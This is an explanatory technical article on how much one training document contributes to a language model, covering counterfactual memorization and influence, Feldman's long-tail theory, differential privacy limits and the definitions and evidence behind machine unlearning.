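# What one training document contributes to a language model: memorized examples and widely supported knowledge

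## Two ways a model can depend on its training documents

A large language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, given the words before it. Its developers train it on a corpus, an enormous collection of documents such as web pages, books, news articles and forum threads. How much the model depends on any one document varies a great deal. Sometimes the model can produce a certain string of words only because of one page. When thousands of pages carry the same information, training without any one of them would produce practically the same model. This difference affects people who ask a company to delete a document and people who want to keep information about a dangerous subject out of a model.

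### What training leaves behind

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the words "so long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, and "of" almost none. To generate text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though most English tokens are close to whole words.

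Training applies the same calculation to text whose continuation is already known. The network computes its probabilities from the beginning of a passage. The training algorithm compares them with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a company explainer last updated in April 2025, gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are largely random early in training and improve over millions of sentences. Developers call this stage pretraining. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, describe two shorter stages that typically follow: fine-tuning on prompts paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human ratings.

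Pretraining treats facts like any other text. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences with the last word missing, including "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A network that gets better at predicting the missing words learns a little arithmetic from the first sentence and a little literary history from the second. It learns both through the same kind of small adjustments to its weights that would make it better at reciting a cookie notice.

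All these adjustments change one shared set of numbers, the model's parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens. That is about 37 tokens per parameter, far more text than the parameters could hold word for word. The model contains no folder of documents and no index that links a sentence to the page it came from. OpenAI says of its own models that they "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. That is right as a description of file storage, but models do reproduce some training passages exactly or almost exactly. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whatever information a model has about its training data must be in its parameters in some form. Nobody can look it up there, though, or erase it like a row in a database, so *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns against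 thinking of a model as a database.

### A phone number and a capital city

A private person's phone number might appear on only one web page in the training corpus, such as a club newsletter, whereas many pages state that Paris is the capital of France. For each fact, we can consider what would change if the developers left out one document that states it and otherwise trained the model in the same way.

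If the newsletter is in the corpus, the model may memorize the number, and someone who types the words that precede it may get the digits back. The model may also fail to memorize it, since the number appears only once among trillions of tokens. Without the newsletter, the model has no source for the digits. A ten-digit number has ten billion possible values, and although an area code reduces that greatly, the model is still very unlikely to produce the right number by chance. Still, Bogen and colleagues point out that a model that has learned what phone numbers look like could generate a particular one even after its developers had removed all the training data associated with it.

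A model retrained without one page that says Paris is the capital of France still gives that answer with nearly the same probability, even if the missing page is an encyclopedia's main article on the city. School exercises, travel guides and quiz pages still state the fact, and many other pages imply it by mentioning the ministries and embassies in Paris. Together the pages are entirely responsible for the answer, but no single page is responsible for it in the way the newsletter is responsible for the phone number.

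Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) turned this comparison into a measure in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. A document's counterfactual memorization is how much better a model predicts that document when it was in the training data than when it was not. Counterfactual influence is the same difference measured on another text, such as how much training on a travel guide helps the model complete a sentence in a school exercise. Zhang and colleagues drew on psychology's distinction between episodic memory, of particular events, and semantic memory, of general knowledge. They would like language models to have general knowledge without remembering particular documents.

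But a difference near zero can mean either that other documents taught the model the same thing or that the model never learned it. A phone number that the model failed to learn scores zero, just as the Paris page does. A model can also depend on a document for some of its content but not the rest. The newsletter also contains ordinary English sentences about a summer barbecue, and the model depends little on the newsletter for those. Most of what a model learns falls between the newsletter and Paris examples, such as a local scandal that four newspapers covered or a theorem that thirty pages explain.

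### Text, facts and capabilities

When people say that a model "remembers" something, they may mean that it can reproduce a text, state a fact, or perform a skill. A model can do one of these without the others, and much of the confusion about deletion comes from treating them as the same thing.

Reciting is the easiest to define. The usual test, which *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) follows, is to give the model the beginning of a training text and see whether it generates the rest exactly. Text that a model reproduces this way is called extractable. Some researchers also count text to which the model merely gives a high probability.

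Knowing a fact means being able to use it in any wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues test for this by asking a model questions about facts it has seen only in documents. A model can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France in any wording without being able to recite any page that states it. The distinction between knowing and reciting nearly disappears for the phone number, because the digits can hardly be worded any other way. A model can also infer facts that no training document states. Hartmann and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one document states that A is a student of B, and another states that B is a professor at university X. A model that can combine the two will output that A studies at X.

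A capability is more general still. Asked to count from 1 to 1,000, a model will most likely do it correctly. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a model can produce a correct string without having memorized it, in this case because it can count. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions generated by another company's system. The model gets better at mathematics, and the developer later has to remove the solutions. If the model merely stops answering the original questions, it may still be using what it learned from the solutions on every new problem.

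### Copies, paraphrases and support

Whether a document matters depends on what else is in the corpus, including other documents that overlap with it. An exact duplicate matches it word for word. A near-duplicate differs slightly in wording or formatting, so a search for identical text misses it. Zhang and colleagues print two news items about stock options that follow one template, with a different company, date and price in each. The phone number could also have near-duplicates if a directory site had copied it and added a country code or removed the spaces. The assumption that it appears on only one page would then be false, and the person who asked for the page's removal might never find out.

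A paraphrase states the same content in different words. "France is governed from its capital, Paris" shares little text with an atlas entry that lists Paris as the capital of France. A program that searches for copied text will not match the two, but the model learns the same fact from both.

The support for a text or fact is the set of all training documents that help a model produce it. For the phone number, the support is essentially the newsletter. For the fact about Paris, it is vast and has no clear boundary, because it includes pages that only imply the fact. Researchers cannot observe support directly, so they use a mention count as a stand-in, which is a rough count of the documents that state or probably state the fact.

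### What "unlearning" sets out to do

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it loses something it learned. Much of the early work responded to privacy law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A company may already have trained a model on the data by the time someone uses that right.

An unlearning method usually takes a forget set, which holds the examples it should remove, and a retain set, which holds the examples whose effect on the model should stay. In the classical version of the problem, the retain set is the rest of the training data, and the ideal result is a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining would achieve this, but for a large model it usually takes far too much computation to repeat for every request, so researchers try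 to approximate the result by adjusting the existing parameters.

A model that meets this ideal may still get examples in the forget set right. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a training set of many circles and a few stars, and a forget set of two circles and one star. A model retrained without the forget set still gets the two circles right, because it learned what it needed from the remaining circles, but it now gets the star wrong. The newsletter is like a star, and any single page about Paris is like a circle.

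Often, however, people want all the circles gone. Triantafillou and colleagues call the first goal "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, of which the forget set is only a sample. Yoon and colleagues address much the same confusion but define the term the opposite way, arguing that "machine unlearning" should refer only to deleting a precisely specified set of data. The terms "document-level removal" and "topic-level removal" avoid this conflict. Document-level removal makes the model behave as if the named documents had never been in training, and topic-level removal makes it behave as if no document on the topic had been.

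Many methods called unlearning only keep certain content out of a model's answers, by training the model to refuse or by filtering its output. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression, as opposed to removal. A model that declines to give out the phone number may still have it in its parameters.

### The two practical questions

Honouring a request to delete the newsletter changes nearly everything that its subject cares about. If the request is to delete a page about Paris, a company could comply perfectly, retrain from scratch without the page, and end up with a model that gives the same answers as before. Yoon and colleagues hold that this is not a failure, because the model is drawing on other documents that the company was entitled to use. They are right about what deletion means, but it doesn't help somebody who wanted the model to stop giving the answer.

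A request to remove a topic does not name the documents to remove. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) separates requests to forget specific text sequences from requests to forget everything about an entity, such as a person, a book or even a capability. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, explain that the broader requests arise because regulators and business customers cannot see the training data, so they name the knowledge that a model should not have. Someone then has to find every document that supports that knowledge, including paraphrases, and decide where the topic stops. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Bogen and colleagues consider what to remove for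 Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue takes out far more than intended. For a sufficiently general capability, there may be no sensible set of documents to remove, a limitation that Triantafillou and colleagues concede in their own definition.

### Kinds of evidence, and why they can disagree

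The most direct evidence on deletion comes from training models with and without chosen documents, which is rarely affordable at full size. Researchers can also add invented text to the training data, so they know exactly how often it appears. Other studies start with a trained model. Some count the copies of a passage in the training data and test whether the model reproduces it, or count the mentions of a fact and test whether the model can answer questions about it. Others try to trace an answer back to the documents that contributed to it. Tests of unlearning methods are relevant to both questions if someone has checked which other training documents contain the same information.

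These approaches can give opposite results for the same text. If a software licence occurs in ten thousand identical copies, a test of recitation will probably find it thoroughly memorized. A test that removes one copy will find no memorization, because the other 9,999 remain. Both results are correct, but only the second test answers a question about deleting one document. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. Their recitals may be identical, but the German speaker relies less on memory because they could have guessed many of the words anyway. Comparing a model with one that was not trained on the text subtracts this guessing, which a recitation test cannot do.

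Failure to recite a text is also weak evidence that a model has not stored it. Extraction finds only what the chosen prompts bring out, so it tends to underestimate what a model has stored, as Hartmann and colleagues note. If the model fails to recite a text after unlearning, the text could have been removed or only suppressed. Mention counts have a different weakness, because facts that many documents state may differ from obscure ones in other ways that make them easier to learn. A count alone cannot separate those influences from the effect of the documents.

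## Theory: why a document matters less when others repeat it

The more of a document a model can predict after training on other documents, the less it can gain from training on the document itself. Suppose a model trained without a certain document already predicts 95% of that document's tokens correctly. Adding the document to the training data can raise this figure by at most five percentage points.

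### Measuring one document's effect

Zhang and colleagues compare many models, each trained on a random part of the corpus. They define the counterfactual memorization of a training text $x$ as the difference between two averages:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model that the training procedure $A$ produces from it, and $M$ measures how well that model predicts $x$. The first average covers the models whose subset contained $x$, and the second covers the rest. Zhang and colleagues use accuracy per token for $M$. They give the model the true text up to each point, take its most probable next token, and count how often that token is correct.

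When models are trained on random subsets of the data, each one counts as a "with" model for the documents in its subset and a "without" model for the rest, so one batch of models gives a score for every document. Training just two models, one with the document and one without, would be simpler, but every document would need its own pair. Two training runs also differ even on identical data, because chance decides things like the order of the documents, and those differences would hide the effect of a single document.

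Counterfactual influence uses the same subtraction but scores the models on another text, $x'$:

$$\mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x')] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x')]$$

If $x'$ is $x$ itself, this is counterfactual memorization again, which is why researchers also call memorization self-influence.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, calculate how much every training document influenced the model's prediction of a given text. They use prediction error instead of accuracy, and reverse the subtraction so that a positive number still means that the document helped. The list of influences for the phone number from the club newsletter would have one large entry and many near zero, while for a sentence about Paris being the capital of France, all the entries would be small. When a text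 has near-duplicates, they share the influence, and Meeus and colleagues found that such texts had lower self-influence than unique ones, although they were easier to extract.

The two averages also show why a text's score is near zero. Both are low if the model never learned the text, and both are high if it learned the content from other documents.

### A toy calculation with copies

A simple calculation, not taken from any study, illustrates how the effect of one copy changes with the number of copies. Suppose a corpus contains $k$ exact copies of a sentence that states a fact, and nothing else in the corpus helps the model learn it. Each copy enters a given training run with probability $r = 0.25$, the fraction of the data that Zhang and colleagues gave each of their models. The model learns the fact if and only if the run includes enough copies.

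If one copy of a sentence is enough for the model to learn it, a particular copy matters only when the other $k-1$ copies are all missing from the run. Each is missing with probability $1-r$, so the effect of the copy is $(1-r)^{k-1}$. With $r = 0.25$, the effect is 1 for a unique sentence, 0.75 for two copies, 0.32 for five and 0.08 for ten.

But a model may need to meet a sentence several times before it learns the fact. If it needs at least $t$ copies, a particular copy matters only when exactly $t-1$ of the others are present. With fewer, the model fails to learn the fact either way, and with more, it learns the fact anyway. The effect of one copy is then

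$$\binom{k-1}{t-1}\, r^{\,t-1}\,(1-r)^{\,k-t}$$

The table compares the two assumptions. The last column gives the share of training runs in which the model knows the fact, assuming that learning it takes three copies.

| Copies in the corpus | Effect of one copy, if one is enough | Effect of one copy, if three are needed | Runs in which the model knows the fact, if three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
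| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 47% |
| 20 | below 0.01 | 0.08 | 91% |
| 30 | below 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% |

If the model needs three copies to learn a fact, the effect of one copy rises with the number of copies, peaks at about 0.31 for eight or nine, and then falls. So a model can depend most on a single document when a moderate number of documents carry the same content. One copy has little effect when there are only three, because the model rarely learns the fact, or when there are thirty, because the model almost always learns it.

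Somebody who requests a deletion wants one document removed from the whole corpus, however, while the sampled score measures the effect of removing it from a random quarter. In the toy model, deleting one copy changes the outcome only if the corpus contains exactly as many copies as the model needs. If one copy is enough and there are two, deleting one changes nothing, although the sampled score is 0.75. If the model needs three copies and there are exactly three, deleting one makes the model lose the fact, although the sampled score is only 0.06. Scores from random subsets can therefore overstate or understate the effect of deleting a text that has a handful of copies. Real training has no such sharp threshold, and a paraphrase may count for more or less than an exact copy, so the actual errors are probably less extreme.

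### Why a model would memorize a rare example at all

Most single documents matter little, but Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that ignoring the unusual ones can make a model less accurate. Statisticians have long used methods that discourage a model from fitting outliers, so that it learns what many examples have in common.

Feldman's theory concerns classifiers, which assign a label to each input, such as "bird" to a photograph. Each label covers many subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species, or of birds close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and the many rare ones form the "long tail" of the distribution. Feldman's standard example is the Zipf distribution, in which the tenth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the most common one, and the hundredth is a hundredth as frequent. A training set drawn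 from such a distribution will include many singletons, which are the only examples of their subpopulations.

If nothing else in the training set indicates a singleton's label, the model can predict that label correctly only by memorizing the example. Whether this helps with new data depends on how common the subpopulation is in the data as a whole. With $n$ training examples, a subpopulation that makes up about $1/n$ of all data will appear again fairly often, and a model that memorized its one example will do better on the later ones. Feldman calls such subpopulations "atypical". Memorizing an example from a far rarer subpopulation, an "outlier", has practically no benefit. But the training procedure cannot distinguish the two cases, because each has only one example in the training set, so it has to memorize the outliers too in order to do well on the atypical subpopulations.

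Feldman proves a lower bound on the price of not doing so:

$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} \;+\; \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons the model gets wrong})$$

The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that exactly one example of it appeared in training. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. In this case, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and singletons make up about 17% of the training set. If there are ten equally common labels and the model guesses at random on singletons, it gets nine in ten of them wrong. Multiplying 0.17 by 0.47 and 0.9 gives about 0.07, so the model's error rate is about seven percentage points higher than it has to be. This is a large increase, because the lowest achievable error rate in this example is about 15%.

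The result depends on four assumptions. First, the other training examples must leave the singleton's label uncertain. Feldman notes that when a mislabelled example belongs to a well-populated group, a model can infer the correct label from the rest of the group, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. Similarly, the model can learn the Paris page's content from the other pages. Second, learning one example must improve predictions on the rest of its subpopulation, which Feldman proves for certain linear classifiers and considers likely for neural networks. Third, subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$ must make up a substantial part of the data. If the tail contains only much rarer subpopulations, ignoring the singletons barely reduces accuracy. Fourth, the training procedure must not have all the frequencies in advance, because it could then skip the outliers without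 losing accuracy.

This theorem is about predicting labels, whereas language models predict text, and Zhang and colleagues adopted only Feldman's definition of memorization. Still, the reasoning suggests why a language model might memorize a phone number that nobody will ask it for. When the number first appears in training, nothing distinguishes it from a rare plant name that will later come up in botany questions. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning*, similarly note that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones look statistically the same during training. Both tend to have high self-influence, but only some of them affect the model's predictions on any test example.

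Later work has extended the theory but done less to establish how widely it applies. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes an information-theoretic proof that accurate learning requires memorizing singletons, but adds that it is unclear how far the settings of such proofs resemble ordinary datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first empirical check of Feldman's theory on language tasks. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

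Feldman also shows that the average memorization score over a training set normally almost equals the model's overfitting, measured as the gap between its accuracy on training examples and its accuracy on new ones. So a model that does almost as well on new documents as on its training documents depends very little on the average training document. It may still depend heavily on a few documents, because a few high scores barely change an average over millions.

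### A guarantee about every single record

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation depends only slightly on any one record in the data. Developers who want it for a model usually limit how far each record can move the parameters during training, and add random noise. In the standard version, which *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) sets out, two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing all the records of one user turns one into the other. A training procedure $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set of outcomes $E$,

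$$\Pr[A(D) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in E] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that no record can change the probability of any outcome by much. The term $\delta$ is a small extra allowance.

This limits memorization directly. Feldman shows that no example's memorization score can exceed $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$, which is about 0.11 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, the formula gives no useful limit because its value is above 1, the highest possible score. The guarantee can still be strong for improbable strings. Suppose a model trained without the newsletter would produce the ten-digit phone number with a probability of one in ten billion. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is zero, training on the newsletter can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in ten billion. If $\delta$ is one in a million, however, the limit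 is about one in a million, so $\delta$ can matter much more than $\varepsilon$ for rare strings.

The same model can learn that Paris is the capital of France. The guarantee compares two corpora that differ by one record, and if that record is a page about Paris, both corpora still contain all the other pages about Paris. Each page can change the model only slightly, but the small changes from thousands of pages add up because they are in the same direction.

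For $k$ records together, the guarantee still holds but becomes much weaker. Researchers call this group privacy. The exponent grows from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$, and *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) gives the matching increase in $\delta$, which becomes

$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the limit on the model's probability of producing the phone number rises to about two in a million if ten documents contain it. With 24 documents, the limit exceeds 1, so it no longer restricts the probability. A nonzero $\delta$ also grows, by a factor of nearly 13,000 for ten documents.

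These limits cap the effect of repeated copies but don't predict its size. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that group guarantees derived only from the single-record guarantee are generally loose. The true effect of 24 copies could therefore be far smaller than the formula allows, and with enough noise a model could fail to learn even a common fact.

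The protection also depends on what counts as one record. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) observes that most earlier work on private machine learning protected individual training examples, and sets out to protect everything that one user contributed. A guarantee for each document would cover the newsletter, but it would weaken if a directory site had copied the number. A guarantee for each user might not help the person whose number it is, because the club's secretary wrote the newsletter. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) raises the general objection that differential privacy protects people only as far as withholding one user's data would, while a secret shared by a whole community may appear in many members' messages.

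Feldman's theory implies that the protection increases error, because a procedure that cannot memorize singletons will do worse on rare cases. The increase is larger for groups with less data. In one of his calculations, keeping every memorization score at or below one half adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 examples, and about 3.5 points for an equally varied group with only 10,000.

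### Two reference models for deletion

Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model trained with differential privacy already meets an approximate standard for removing any single document, so the developer can leave the model unchanged when asked to delete one. Removing a whole concept from the same model would require a substantial change.

Their definitions explain why. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set, and $S^{\text{full}}$ the set of all examples in $D$ of the concept that $S$ represents. Document-level removal aims for $A(D \setminus S)$, the model that retraining without the forget set would produce. Topic-level removal aims for $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, the model that retraining without any example of the concept would produce. Because training involves chance, neither is a single fixed model. The standard definition of document-level removal therefore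 requires the unlearning method's outcomes to have nearly the same probabilities as those of retraining, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limiting the difference as in differential privacy.

An unlearning method receives only the forget set in both cases. To remove a whole topic, it must therefore generalize from those examples to others outside the set, much as ordinary learning does. The two goals coincide if the forget set contains every example of the concept.

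The effect of document-level removal on a model depends on the forget set's self-influence and on its influence on other examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call cross-influence. If both are low, little changes, as with the Paris page. If self-influence is high and cross-influence is low, the model can no longer predict the forget set but otherwise works as before, as would happen with the newsletter's phone number. If both are high, the model also gets worse on other texts. That could happen if the forget set held the only detailed account of a rare disease and the model relied on it to answer doctors' questions about the disease.

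Yoon and colleagues accept that last outcome. In their view, if a model has a useful ability that it would lack after retraining without the forget set, correct removal has to take that ability away. They would not count a method that deliberately preserves the ability as unlearning, however useful the method might be.

Triantafillou and colleagues do not discuss documents with low self-influence and high cross-influence. Such documents are probably uncommon, because Zhang and colleagues found that training texts with low memorization scores had little influence on any of the texts they tested.

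Triantafillou and colleagues consider a forget set that contains only examples with very low memorization scores. They write that the proper response to a request for document-level removal is then to leave the model as it is, because retraining without those examples would produce practically the same model. This is awkward for people who request deletions, since by this definition a company could comply with a request to remove the Paris page without changing the model.

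Leaving the model alone is right only if the forget set as a whole has little effect, which usually means that enough support remains in the retain set. Documents with low individual scores can still have a large effect together. In the toy calculation where one copy is enough, each of ten copies has an effect of only 0.08, but the model knows the fact in 94% of runs, and deleting all ten copies reduces that to zero. Triantafillou and colleagues recognize this problem for differential privacy, noting that larger forget sets need the weaker group guarantee. Their general statement about forget sets with low memorization scores needs the same qualification.

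The choice of reference model also determines which tests make sense. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. If the attack fails on every document in the forget set, that is some evidence of document-level removal but not of topic-level removal, because the model may have learned the topic from documents outside the forget set.

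### Objections and limits

Triantafillou and colleagues answer the objection that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that these labels could refer to either a method's input or its result. If a developer gives a method ten documents, the method might change nothing, remove only what those documents contributed, or remove an entire concept, and it is unclear which of these results people would call data unlearning. Their complaint about loose usage is fair, but their answer relies mostly on the reference models, which one could also attach to the old labels. Yoon and colleagues say they would accept qualifiers like these, as long as authors tied them to explicit guarantees.

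The other objection is that papers don't need a shared vocabulary if each one states clearly which problem it addresses. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that coordinating definitions across a large, fast-growing literature would be difficult, but they think it is worth the effort because researchers could then compare results more easily and choose methods and tests that suit their problem.

Retraining is a debatable standard for checking a deletion. A retrained model may invent an answer because the evidence for the right one is gone, and nobody is likely to retrain one of the largest models just for this check. Yoon and colleagues treat invented answers as an expected result of removing information. They also argue that a definition can be correct even if it is too expensive to test exactly, and that researchers who cannot retrain should say which substitute they used. That seems right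 for document-level removal, where the forget set is a definite list and the only obstacles to retraining are money and computing power.

Topic-level removal has a deeper problem, because the reference model itself may be unclear. Triantafillou and colleagues call their definition a sketch and acknowledge that developers may be unable to identify every example of a concept. A sample also doesn't determine which concept to remove. Ten pages about Paris could represent Paris, French cities or capitals in general, and each interpretation gives a different $S^{\text{full}}$ and retrained model. Researchers who work with other people's models often don't know what was in the training data, so their forget sets may contain texts the model was never trained on. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that the definition could be broadened to allow for this.

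They set a firmer limit for general capabilities. Their definition applies only if removing a well-defined set of training examples gives a meaningful model to compare with. Their counterexample is edge detection, the ability to find the outlines of objects in an image. Many different training images may contribute to it, and no natural subset of them is "the edge detection data". They leave such capabilities out of scope and say that removing them may require different definitions. A developer who wanted a language model that could not count would face the same problem, because almost any document with dates, prices or a numbered list provides some training in counting.

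## Experiments that retrain without chosen documents

Feldman and Zhang compared image classifiers trained with and without particular examples in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to language models. Researchers later added near-duplicates to the training data, or removed every exact copy of a passage and retrained. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, because each comparison takes at least one extra training run and sometimes hundreds.

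### Scores from 400 small models

Zhang and colleagues used three collections of English text: news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and Wikipedia articles (Wiki40B). They took about 2.1 million documents from each and trained 400 models per collection. Each model had about 112 million parameters and trained on a random quarter of the documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300.

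Averaging over this many models keeps chance differences between training runs from hiding a document's effect. The difference in accuracy on a document between two single models varies about 1.4 times as much as one model's accuracy does from run to run. The difference between an average over 100 models and an average over 300 varies only about 0.12 times as much. To check how many models they needed, the researchers ranked the documents with separate groups of models and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings began to level off at 96 models per group, and 192 models gave practically the same ranking as all 400.

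In the news collection, unusual documents scored highest. A bulletin in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it were 65 percentage points more accurate at predicting its tokens than models not trained on it. A recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles and a page mixing English and Arabic both scored about 0.58. A news report about a Texas school that suspended a student scored 0.28. The two templated news items about stock options scored about 0.04.

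Badly formatted pages and pages in foreign languages often scored low because even models trained on them predicted them poorly. Scores peaked for documents of middling difficulty, which a model can learn but can't predict well without training on them. To distinguish low-scoring documents that are hard from those that are easy, Zhang and colleagues also added the two averages together. The sum is high for a document that every model predicts well and low for one that every model predicts poorly.

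Scores also varied by source. Pages from the United Nations' digital library, many of them multilingual, and television listings tended to score high. Scores were lower for a commentary site that often quotes other news outlets and for a site with nearly the same page for every American zip code.

About 38,000 of the news documents had at least one near-duplicate in the collection. Among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to score lower, as the theory predicts. The correlation was moderate, at -0.39, so a linear fit on the number of near-duplicates accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores.

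The researchers compared C4 with a version from which an earlier project had removed near-duplicates, about 3% of the documents, and found no significant difference in the scores. The filter was conservative and left many template pages, such as placeholder pages for former school pupils that differ only in the person's name and school. It hardly affected the documents with the highest scores.

Those placeholder pages scored between 0.02 and 0.04, but the models may still have learned private details from them, because the score is an average over all the tokens on a page. Suppose five of a page's 130 tokens name the school. A model that already knew the rest of the template and learned only those five tokens from the page gains 5/130, or about 0.04. A document can therefore score low even if the model has completely memorized the one detail that somebody wants deleted, such as the school's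 name or the phone number in a long club newsletter.

### Influence on other texts

Zhang and colleagues used the same models to measure how much each training document improved performance on validation texts, which none of the models had trained on. For most of these texts, any single training document made almost no difference.

The exceptions were mainly copies. A Reuters story about archaeologists in Israel raised accuracy by 0.38 on a second copy, which was in the validation set because its web address was slightly different. The influence was 0.07 between two newspapers' versions of an ice hockey match report that shared long passages, and 0.04 between two reports of a turkey recall. When the influence was below 0.02, the researchers could see no connection between the two documents.

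Low-scoring documents had little influence on any validation text, but documents that scored above 0.4 also had less influence than those with somewhat lower scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the highest-scoring documents are low-quality text that a model can only memorize, which does not help it with anything else. In Feldman's terms, these would be outliers. Some may also have contained useful information that was not relevant to any text in the fairly small validation set.

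This is the best direct evidence that a typical document makes no noticeable difference to what a model predicts elsewhere, but the models were small and trained for 60 passes over their data. Developers of large models usually make far fewer passes, and these models began to overfit after about five. On the news collection, their final accuracy was 47.6% on training documents and 31.1% on new ones. Feldman showed that the average memorization score nearly equals this gap, which implies an average of about 0.16. A model trained on its corpus only once has a much smaller gap, so its average score should also be much lower. Scores rose with the number of passes, though 85% of the news documents never scored above 0.2. The ranking of documents probably carries over to larger models better than the scores themselves.

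Small models may also understate how much a document influences texts that say the same thing in different words. When a document strongly influenced another text in this experiment, the two usually shared much of their wording. Zhang and colleagues expect more capable models to show strong influence between paraphrases too, but they did not test this.

### Low self-influence and high risk

Near-duplicates in real corpora differ from unique documents in many ways, so Meeus and colleagues made their own near-duplicates. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters, on questions and answers from a public dataset. One thousand of these records were unique. For another hundred, they added four altered versions of each, with one random token of the answer replaced in each version. They then trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the 1,500 records.

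Average self-influence was 1.410 for the unique records and 0.495 for those with near-duplicates. These figures measure a reduction in prediction error, so they can't be compared with the accuracy scores above. If the error is the usual average per token, training on a record made its tokens, on average, about four times as probable if the record was unique and about 1.6 times as probable if it had near-duplicates.

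Meeus and colleagues also gave a model the questions and compared its answers with the originals using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts have in common. The model reproduced records with near-duplicates more closely than unique records, with an average score of 0.363 compared with 0.070, even though the records with near-duplicates had only about a third as much self-influence each.

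Both results follow from how much similar text the models trained on. Each record had a one-half probability of entering a training run, so 15 in 16 of the models trained without a given record had trained on at least one of its four near-duplicates. Leaving out the record itself therefore made little difference. The reproduction test instead measures what all five versions contributed together, and a model that trains on five nearly identical records trains on the text about five times as often as it would with one.

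A low self-influence score therefore means that deleting one document would change little, and a model may still reproduce the document's contents. When a document has near-duplicates, the model is more likely to reproduce the text, and deleting only the document named in a removal request does less to prevent this.

BLEU measures partial overlap, however, and a score of 0.363 is well short of exact recitation. In one published example, the question is where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from. The model reproduced most of the original answer, including two rejected names for the fish, but gave the wrong person and decade, the two facts that the question was about. This matters for personal data, because the name or number is usually what the person wants removed.

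Meeus and colleagues propose looking at all the influences on a text instead of self-influence alone. Their influence margin is the largest influence on a text divided by the second largest. It averaged 9.1 for unique records, where the record itself was by far the most important source, and 1.3 for records with near-duplicates, where another version mattered almost as much. A margin near 1 therefore suggests that a close substitute will remain in the training data after one document is deleted.

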